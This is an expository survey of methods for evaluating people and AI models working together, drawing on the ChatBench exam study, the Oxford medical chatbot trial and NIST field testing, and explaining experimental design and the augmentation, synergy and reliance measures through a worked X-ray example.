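# Evaluating systems in which humans and AI act together: what is tested, by whom, and how results are validated

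## What a human-AI system is and what it means to test one

A human-AI system is one or more people and one or more AI models working on a task through an interface. Examples include a student checking homework with a chatbot, a radiologist reading scans that software has already marked, and an office worker whose word processor suggests how to end each sentence. Researchers have mostly measured AI with model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model is scored on without a person taking part. The score describes the model, but how well someone does with it also depends on what they ask, accept, change and ignore. The most direct way to learn that is to study people using the model.

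### The parts, and one question followed through them

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides a human-AI system into an AI model, a user interface, and the logic that converts what the user enters into input for the model. The definition should also include the user, because results vary between users of the same software.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes the connecting logic as a loop. The user does something, such as clicking "send". The software builds a prompt, passes it to the model and displays the output, and the user acts again. Developers make choices at every step. The prompt may contain only the user's words, or the earlier conversation too, or text that the developer fixed in advance. Model settings make the output more or less varied. The screen may show one suggestion or several, and an intrusive display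 can distract a writer. These choices can matter even in tests without human users. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, a study of prompts from two benchmarks, found differences in consistency, wording and grounding across interfaces and search settings, even where overall accuracy was about the same.

The accuracy figures alone would not have shown this. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) calls for evaluations that account for the interface people use to access a model.

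*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, with the help of a chatbot. In one question, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the task is to say which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. The answer is 559, which rounds to 600. On a benchmark, the model receives the whole question with its four options and picks one. When a person is involved, the result can change in four places.

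The result can change with the question the person asks. Someone might type only "what rounds to 500?" and leave out the answer options. Chang and colleagues found that users often asked a related but different question, sometimes without information that the problem needed. Leaving out the options also changes the model's answer, because it can then at best offer a range, such as 450 to 549. The person has to compare that range with the four options, and may make a mistake or notice one in the model's reasoning. Finally, the person decides what to submit, which need not be the chatbot's answer.

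Chang and colleagues traced where errors arose in more than 300 conversations that ended with the person giving a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. The model gave no clear answer in 43% of these conversations and a wrong one in 21%. In the remaining 36%, the conversation contained the right answer but the person chose a different one. In most of these failures, then, the problem arose before the person's final choice. Conversation could also help. Among questions that GPT-4o alone almost always got wrong but a person working with it got right, the model had supplied the correct answer in 49% of conversations.

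Only 34% of all conversations ran as a benchmark assumes, with the person copying the question almost exactly, the model answering and the person submitting that answer. GPT-4o sorted the conversations, so its errors affect the percentages. Both models in the study are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may well prompt the person for the missing options, but a result can still change at the same four places.

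How much each of them matters depends on who makes the decision. *Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Fragiadakis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types of system: human-centric, in which a person decides with AI support; AI-centric, in which the AI leads with little human intervention; and "symbiotic", in which the two share decisions. The exam study is human-centric.

### Five differences from a benchmark

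A human-AI evaluation differs from a model benchmark in its answers to all five questions on SPHERE, a reporting card that Ma and colleagues designed.

| | Model benchmark | Human-AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | A model's answers to fixed inputs | People, model and interface working together |
| Procedure | Score each answer against a key or rubric | Have people do a task; record the result and often the conversation and their opinions |
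| Who takes part | No users; software, a model or a human rater scores the answers | Intended users, experts or paid volunteers |
| Duration | Usually one sitting of computing | Minutes to months of people's time |
| Checks on the result | Repeated runs, inspection of the questions, comparison of automatic scores with human ones | The same checks on scoring, plus checks on the comparison between groups and on who took part |

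The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used both model testing and field testing on the same applications in the pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. In model testing, NIST (2025) gave the applications prompts written in advance. In field testing, people used them as they might in ordinary life. NIST also ran red teaming, in which people tried to make the applications break their rules. One meal planner got a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field, while one TV application got 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in the field.

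Some of that is an artefact, because the field scores average expert annotators' labels with users' own ratings, while fixed prompts have no users to rate them. But the same reversal appears in the annotators' labels alone, at 6.30 against 3.56 for the meal planner and 2.29 against 3.58 for the TV application. The choice of prompts is a likelier reason. NIST's eight prompts for the meal planner included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", while field testers asked about their own diets. These are example scores from a small pilot, so they support only the modest conclusion that fixed prompts can make an application look better or worse than it does in use.

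Several of NIST's fixed prompts open with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", although nobody was replying to the system. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call a test interactive only if what the system meets next depends partly on what it did before, so a script with many turns doesn't qualify. They write an evaluation as a function E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator accepts and Y is the resulting judgement. For a typical benchmark, X contains final answers, whereas for an interactive evaluation it contains whole trajectories, meaning the sequence of actions, replies and changes along the way. The notation separates two things a study can get wrong, the evidence it collects and the way it judges that evidence. Researchers who record an entire conversation but score only the last line have the evidence for a claim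 about the process but have not measured the process.

A test can involve people and still not be interactive. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* classifies a study as static if people judge single replies.

 

The length of an interaction matters for a related reason. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply might pass a safety test while the student slowly comes to depend on the companion. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) raises the same objection to benchmarks that score isolated responses, even benchmarks of effects on people.

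Benchmarks have checks too. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends checking automatic scoring by comparing it with human judgements on a representative sample. This check does not measure whether the AI improves what a user can do compared with, for instance, an internet search. The guide leaves that question to "human uplift studies", which are outside its scope.

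### Testing a part and testing the whole

A researcher evaluating a writing assistant that proposes sentences while someone drafts a letter can test the model inside it or the whole assistant with a writer using it. In either case, the researcher can ask whether the thing under test does its own job well or whether people benefit from it. The terms for this second distinction, intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, go back to work by Karen Spärck Jones and Julia Galliers in 1995. *Evaluating NLG systems* (van Miltenburg, 2023) explains intrinsic evaluation as assessing a system's output in isolation, and extrinsic evaluation as assessing its downstream effects.

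Both the model and the whole system can be tested intrinsically or extrinsically. Rating the model's proposed sentences for grammar and relevance is an intrinsic test of the model. Putting a new model into the same assistant and seeing whether writers produce better letters is an extrinsic test of the model. Asking writers whether the assistant's buttons and menus are easy to use is an intrinsic test of the whole system. An extrinsic test of the whole system compares people who have the assistant with people who do not, by their letters or by how long they took to write them.

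A high rating for a letter written with an AI assistant does not prove that the assistant works, because the writer may have deleted every suggestion. *CoCo Matrix* (2024), a study of co-writing with AI, notes that evaluations often centre on the final product and describes a more recent interest in the writing process, including what the writer contributed. A record of edits can show who wrote what, but not how good the letter would have been without the assistant.

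Extrinsic tests have long been used in language generation. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a 1999 study that judged computer-written instructions by the number of mistakes people made when they followed them. The survey describes these tests as the most meaningful kind, but also expensive and hard to run, so researchers often use intrinsic evaluation instead. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports a 2015 count in which about 75% of published language-generation systems relied on it. Intrinsic scores would be a fair substitute if they tracked the benefit to users, but *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) found conflicting results on how well automatic scores, human ratings and measures of behaviour agree, and the level of agreement varied by task.

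### The vocabulary of an experiment

Testing whether users gain from an AI assistant means comparing results with and without it, and most of the terms in this field exist to make that comparison trustworthy. Suppose researchers recruit 200 office workers to write a letter of complaint, 100 with the assistant and 100 without. Each of these conditions is called an arm. The people without the assistant are the control group, and their letters show roughly what the others would have written unaided. A computer decides at random who goes into which arm, which is called random assignment. If people chose for themselves, practised writers might favour the assistant, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

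Suppose the letters score an average of 68 points out of 100 with the assistant and 62 without it (the numbers are invented). A different group of 200 workers would have produced a slightly different gap. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If the 95% interval runs from 2 to 10 points, the data are compatible with a benefit anywhere from slight to substantial. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

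The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference. In this example it is about 0.003. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the assistant is useless. It is also a poor guide to the size of the benefit, since a very large study can produce a tiny p-value even when the benefit is too small for anyone to notice. The interval is usually more useful.

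The letter experiment is between-subjects because each arm has different people. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under both conditions, writing one letter with the assistant and another without. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise caused by differences in writing ability, so a smaller study can detect the same effect. But the first attempt may influence the second. Researchers often have half the participants start with the assistant and half without, so that practice does not favour either condition.

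Chang and colleagues used both designs, randomly assigning participants either to go straight to the chatbot or to answer each question alone first. Answering alone first let the researchers compare each person's answers before and after using the chatbot, but they suspected that it would change how people used the chatbot, and that people in ordinary life mostly go straight to it. The paired answers also let them measure how often individual answers changed, which averages don't show. With the chatbot, 54% of initially wrong answers became right, and 10% of initially right answers became wrong. Some of the improvement could come from looking at a question twice, since no group had a second try without AI.

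### Where the methods came from

The oldest source of this work is human factors research, which studies people at work with machines. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the easy parts of an operator's job leaves the hard parts to a person who now gets less practice. The field's lasting lesson for AI is to study the setting as well as the device. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only there. Around the same time, computer scientists were running experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which a person sees an AI's recommendation and then makes a choice. In 2021, for example, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied whether explanations from an AI helped a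 person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

Researchers who study generated language were late to adopt experiments. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, found that none of the 25 papers from the field's 1990 conference included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, automatic scores that compare a generated text with a human-written one had become the norm in translation and summarisation. In 2022, Lee and colleagues returned to testing with users, collecting 1,015 records of people working with four language models on five tasks, from crosswords to metaphors. Those models, three of them versions of GPT-3, are now outdated, but later studies such as Chang and colleagues' built directly on the approach. Randomised trials of language systems have since begun to appear in medicine, where such trials are routine, but Reiter reports that they were still very rare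 in language-processing research in 2026.

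## Why a model's test score does not show how people will do with it

Developers usually announce a new model with its benchmark scores, and it is natural to read a high score as a sign that the model will help its users. The case for testing with people as well has three premises:

1. When someone uses a model for help, what matters is what that person achieves with it.
2. Conversation causes losses and gains that the model's own score leaves out.
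3. Researchers cannot yet predict those losses and gains from benchmarks, or from simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people.

If all of this is true, anyone who wants to know how people will do with a model has to test people using it. Much of the evidence comes from a medical trial that the University of Oxford calls the largest user study of its kind (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*).

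### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants imagined they were the patient and said which health service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

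The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, depending on the group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the scenarios and both questions directly.

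| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

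On average, the models working alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The models alone chose the right service in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's result. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. People in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

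The most quoted figure, the 60-point gap on conditions, is hard to interpret. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, list length explains some of the gap. The choice of service has a single right answer, so its gap of about 12 points is a safer measure of how much worse people using the models did than the models alone, though it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

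### Where the conversations failed

Performance dropped at two stages. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than they did alone, which suggests that users had not given them all the necessary information. People then left relevant conditions out of their final answers even when the chatbot had named them. This second drop was larger, from about 69% to under 34.5%. In the exam study by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, most failures happened before the person's final choice.

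The chatbots' suggestions help explain the second drop. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions little better than chance.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more later. One person with the symptoms of gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models made mistakes too. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

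The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints part of another conversation. The user described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. A second user described much the same symptoms but added that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly advised this user to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the two conversations as an example of inconsistency, but the conversations also show that the advice can depend heavily on one detail that a patient does not know is important. Doctors ask about such details, and Bean and colleagues argue that a chatbot for patients will need the same skill.

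The trial's limits could have skewed its results in either direction. Participants were paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms. Real patients might try harder to describe what is wrong, but they might also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios covered common conditions, and people might gain more from a chatbot when they have never heard of the illness.

### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

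Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have revealed the problem. For the first, they took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results in each scenario. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

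The exam scores were predictably higher, since answering an exam question is a different task. They were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, which is more serious because it means the scores did not show which scenarios people would find hard. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) suggests this is because medical benchmarks start from a case that somebody has already described clearly. Patients have to describe their own case, and they may be vague or play down their symptoms.

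For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three chatbots. Across 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, both higher than the rates for real people. Their results were also far more uniform, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model they chose the right service either every time or never.

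The researchers then checked whether people did better on the scenarios where the simulated patients did better. A slope of 1 would mean that ten extra points for the simulated patients went with ten extra points for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service and around zero for naming conditions. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and the simulated patients all came from one model given one set of instructions. The results show that this simulation failed, but a better one might succeed.

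### Exam questions turned into conversations

ChatBench, the dataset from Chang and colleagues' exam study, allows a stricter comparison because the model and the people answered the same questions. The model's accuracy still poorly predicted the accuracy of people using it, with a correlation across questions of about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chang and colleagues calculated that, allowing for the limited number of answers collected per question, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using the model were as accurate as the model alone.

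Part of the error came from the answer format. Many benchmarks require the model to reply with a single letter, and in this dataset, scores obtained that way differed from users' average accuracy by 21 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, the error fell to 10 points. Developers could make that change without recruiting participants.

Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the difference between models. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b when both worked alone. The difference shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 among people who first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, but a company deciding whether the better model is worth its price also needs to know how much better people do with it.

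People sometimes improve on a model's answers. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, which made more mistakes for them to catch, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

Simulated users also showed some promise in ChatBench. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of the questions and had it play the user on the other 159. Before training, the simulator made too few of the mistakes people make. Training raised its correlation with real users' accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was Llama. For Llama, though, the model's free-text score alone had a correlation of 0.61, so the simulation added very little. The third premise is therefore too strong. Researchers can predict roughly how people will do, but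 the best simulation here needed thousands of real conversations about the same kind of task.

### Trials with newer models

Both studies used only models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. Trials with models from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results, and they cover other tasks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models of mid-2025. Those models were already outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks, but only 4 of the 77 people who had them finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who did not. The benchmarks were a poor guide to these results, and so were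 the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected success rates of 27% and 12%.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. People with the models got further through the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit.

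Models from 2025 made a much clearer difference on biology questions that people answered at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with access to these models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for beginners with only the internet. Yet the models often did better alone than the people using them, so a study can find that AI helps people a lot and also that much of a model's ability is lost when people use it.

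The user's prior knowledge may matter as well as the model's quality. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and those without one in 32.4%. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge a list of suggestions, which the Oxford participants found difficult. The two trials differ in other ways too, so prior knowledge is only a plausible explanation for their different results.

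Newer models did not fix every problem with searching by chat. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people look for events in a catalogue of several thousand, using filters, a chatbot or both. The main effect was similar with gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4. People often asked for kinds of event that the catalogue did not contain, or searched too narrowly. A list of filters shows people what is available, while an empty chat box does not, however good the model is. Allu and Kagan recommend adding chat to filters rather than replacing them.

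### Objections to each step

People increasingly hand whole tasks to AI. If a software agent fixes bugs overnight, its owner cares mostly about how many it fixes, and a benchmark measures something close to that. The argument for testing with people applies to assisted use, so it becomes weaker as assisted use becomes less common. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures that suggest assisted use is becoming more common: AI assisted a person in 52% of the tasks in the company's usage data, up from 47% in 2025. Those figures come from automatically classifying the tasks of one company's users, and a percentage does not show how much work people delegate in total.

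Delegating a task to an AI also does not always remove people from it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which need thorough testing on their own but share the road with human drivers and are monitored by human operators. In the Oxford trial, delegation was not an option. The models scored 94.9% when given the complete scenario, but a real patient has no such document to hand over, so someone has to describe the symptoms, and this was one of the points where the conversations failed.

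Better design might reduce the losses. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people brought their own health questions to two chatbots in random order, and rated the one that asked for more context as more helpful. Asking for context addresses one of the failures in the Oxford study, although a helpful conversation does not always lead to a correct decision. Newer products can also fail even without a user involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Given cases written by clinicians, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice changed when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Researchers can therefore study some effects of wording without participants, if they know which wordings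 to try.

The gap between a model's score alone and the lower score of people using it is a poor measure of progress by itself, because it can grow while both scores improve. If a new model scores 20 points higher alone and its users score 10 points higher, the gap grows by 10 points.

The practical objection is that studies with people are slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the last one. Not every study is expensive, though. Participants in the Oxford study received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total. Still, many researchers use cheaper methods. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom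 assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on people's own reports, with some checks of chatbot output.

### Three tiers of testing

Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection about cost by proposing different tests for different purposes. Developers would screen every model for basic ability with ordinary benchmarks, which are fast and cheap. They would try out designs quickly using substitutes for human studies, such as simulated users. Tests with real participants would be for systems close to release, or for establishing how well people and AI perform in a new field.

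The middle tier, testing with simulated users, is the weak point. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial did much better than real ones, so a developer relying on them would have been too optimistic about all three chatbots. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably show too little bias, tiredness and emotion, and would not replace real participants with them. A poor simulation does limited harm if a human test always follows before release, but more if a deadline leads the developer to skip that test, or if poor simulated results lead the developer to reject a design that would have worked for people.

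They also consider whether people vary too much for results to be reproducible. They suggest using established methods, such as larger samples and within-subjects designs, and measuring how skilled participants are at using AI. They argue that researchers could not simply borrow measures of trust and mental effort from the study of human-computer interaction, because those measures rely on surveys or trained observers, which would not work for a public ranking with hundreds of entries.

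A proposed first benchmark would use real problems from open-source software projects. Developers would work alone, work alongside an AI, or hand work over to it and review the result later. In a fourth arm, the AI would work alone. Researchers would record how many problems each arm solved, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after, to see whether the developers had learned anything.

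### The separate argument about replacing people

Kulveit and colleagues want to change how researchers evaluate AI mainly because they think benchmarks influence what developers build, and less to improve prediction. They argue that if researchers call a problem solved once an AI beats people at it, developers will build systems that replace people. This could lower wages, increase inequality and eventually leave people with little control. Tests of people and AI together would instead reward systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty and help their users learn.

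The two arguments are independent. A benchmark that perfectly predicted users' results could still encourage developers to replace workers. Someone who welcomes automation still has reason to care that people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine.

There is less direct evidence for the social argument. Kulveit and colleagues draw on economic research into the effects of technology that replaces or complements labour, but they acknowledge that economists have seldom studied how benchmarks and rankings affect what gets built. Testing people and AI together also might not have the effect Kulveit and colleagues hope for. Their proposal includes a condition in which the AI works alone. If the AI does best in that condition, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' study, an employer could take the result as a reason to remove the person.

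## What the combined result is compared with

A doctor who works with an AI model may do better than she would alone and still do worse than the model would alone. Whether the AI helped depends on which comparison the researchers make. The two comparisons have separate names:

augmentation = (human with AI) − (human alone)

synergy = (human with AI) − (human alone or AI alone, whichever is better)

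Augmentation measures what a person gains from having the AI, so calculating it takes two arms, one with the AI and one without. Synergy compares the pair with the better of the two working alone, so it needs a third arm in which the AI handles the same cases by itself. Many papers call positive synergy "complementarity". Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, write the condition as L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is a loss and lower is better. They require the pair to be strictly better because a pair that only matches its better member has not made up for the effort of coordinating.

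### One hundred X-rays

Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each read the same 100 X-rays and say whether a bone is broken. The radiologist gets 60 right and the AI gets 80 (the numbers are invented).

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Radiologist wrong | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They disagree on 44 X-rays, and since the answer is yes or no, one of them is right each time. Someone who always sided with the right one would score 48 + 32 + 12 = 92, which is the score of a perfect combination of their answers. Both give the same wrong answer on the last 8 X-rays.

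The radiologist reads the X-rays again with the AI's answers on her screen. She never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. She adopts the AI's answer in 24 of the 32 cases that only the AI had right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 12 that only she had right. The pair scores 48 + 24 + 6 = 78, so augmentation is +18 and synergy is −2.

With the AI's help, the radiologist correctly read 24 X-rays that she misread alone, and misread 6 that she got right alone. She corrected 6 of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overruled it 8 times. Researchers who tested only the radiologist with and without the AI would see just the net gain of 18. They could accurately report a large improvement, yet a hospital that followed their advice would misread two more X-rays in every hundred than if it had used the AI's answers unchanged. More data from those two arms would not reveal this. *Complementarity in human-AI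 collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies showing a gain over unaided people often do not check whether the pair also outperforms the AI alone.

Published results show how much a comparison can miss when one arm is left out. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems* (Campero and colleagues, 2022) collected scores from experiments published in 2021, two of which have the same augmentation as the radiologist.

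| Accuracy, % | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (invented) | 60 | 80 | 78 | +18 | −2 |
| Answering questions | 57 | 50 | 75 | +18 | +18 |
| Editing food ingredients | 17 | 75 | 35 | +18 | −40 |

People editing food ingredients doubled their accuracy with the AI's help but still got fewer than half as many right as the AI did. If the table showed only the human arms, the three rows would look equally successful.

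### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

The pair's score depends on what the radiologist does when she and the AI disagree. Underreliance means keeping a wrong answer when the AI has the right one, which she does in 8 of 32 cases. Overreliance means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, which she does in 6 of 12. Her rates of appropriate reliance are 75% (24/32) when the AI is right and 50% (6/12) when it is wrong. Researchers need both rates because someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

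Not all papers use the same denominator for overreliance. Li and Nakahara calculate separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI proposals, regardless of what the person would have answered alone. Measured this way, the radiologist's overreliance rises from 50% to 70%, because she ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including 8 in which she would have made the same mistake alone. The rate that excludes those 8 cases seems a better measure of the AI's influence on her.

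The rates can also suggest the wrong remedy. They make overreliance look like the radiologist's worse fault, so a manager might tell her to trust the AI less. Yet she would have scored 80 if she had accepted every answer it gave. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contradiction in published experiments. A human-AI pair that scores below the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, but researchers who look at individual errors find that most of the lost points came from accepting bad advice.

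Their solution is to separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she picks the occasions. They define the reliance level as the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the two disagreed:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's answer)

The radiologist follows the AI in 24 + 6 = 30 of 44 disagreements, so γ is 68%. Guo and colleagues then compare her with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same information, draws the best possible conclusions from it and chooses between the two answers. This takes four scores:

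1. The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better overall, here 80.
2. The benchmark is the best score the imaginary decision-maker can reach with the information available.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score she can reach if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
4. The last is the real person's score, here 78.

The drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, the score lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. The drop from the constrained benchmark to the real score is the discrimination loss, the score lost by following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark so that they can compare experiments with different scoring.

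If the X-rays contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 92, and reaching it requires following the AI 32 times. A perfect reader who could follow the AI only 30 times would miss two of those cases and score 90. The radiologist's reliance loss is then 2 points and her discrimination loss is 12. Persuading her to trust the AI more would recover very little, so she needs help telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

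But 92 is only an upper limit, because the X-rays may not contain enough information to reach it. Suppose the best available guide is the radiologist's own hunch about when to overrule the AI. She kept her answer in 14 disagreements, and the AI was right in 8 of them, so following it was the better choice even when she doubted it most. The ideal decision-maker would then always follow the AI and score 80, and one who could follow it in only 30 cases would score 78, as the radiologist did. Her discrimination loss is now zero, and her only mistake was relying on the AI too little.

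Researchers therefore have to estimate what people could have known. This is hard when every case is different, as with texts. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating each case as if its outcome were predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their main analysis uses the upper bound, which tends to make discrimination losses look large, but they report that the lower bound supported the same conclusions.

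One of the experiments Guo and colleagues reanalysed is the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. They therefore suggest designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to fail instead of trying to adjust people's overall trust.

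This method works only if researchers know what each person would have answered without the advice. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may change how they use the AI, as Chang and colleagues suspected in their exam study.

### Where synergy can come from

A radiologist and an AI can together outperform the AI alone only if the radiologist judges some cases better than the AI does. Hemmer and colleagues attribute such differences to one party having information the other lacks, or to the two processing the same information differently. In one of their experiments, people and an AI estimated house prices from the same tabular data, but only the people also saw a photograph of the house. In another, people and AI models with different strengths classified images. Both kinds of difference increased the potential gain from working together, and the pairs did better than either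 the person or the AI alone.

Hemmer and colleagues also divide the possible gain into two parts. The inherent part comes from choosing the better of the two individual answers in each case, and the collaborative part comes from reaching an answer better than both. In the X-ray example, the inherent part is the 12 cases that only the radiologist got right, and the collaborative part is the 8 that both got wrong. Choosing between two finished answers can therefore score at most 92, though the pair might score higher if they can question each other.

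There is some evidence that people and chatbots can together reach correct answers that neither would be likely to reach alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the exam data from Chang and colleagues, looking at cases where both the person and the model would probably have got the question wrong. Together, the person and model were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than if they had deferred to the more accurate party on each question, with a 95% range from 0.9 to 8.1. The gain is small, but it would be hard to produce just by choosing well between the person's answer and the model's.

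When Riedl and Weidmann applied similar methods to the data from Bansal and colleagues, where people saw advice but could not reply to it, the pairs did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. The radiologist likewise drops from 12 right to 6 on the 20 X-rays that the AI misread. On the law-school questions, the pairs' advantage over both the person alone and the AI alone disappeared once Riedl and Weidmann treated those questions as a sample from a larger set, which is a reason for caution about any synergy found on a few dozen fixed questions.

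### Ratios instead of differences

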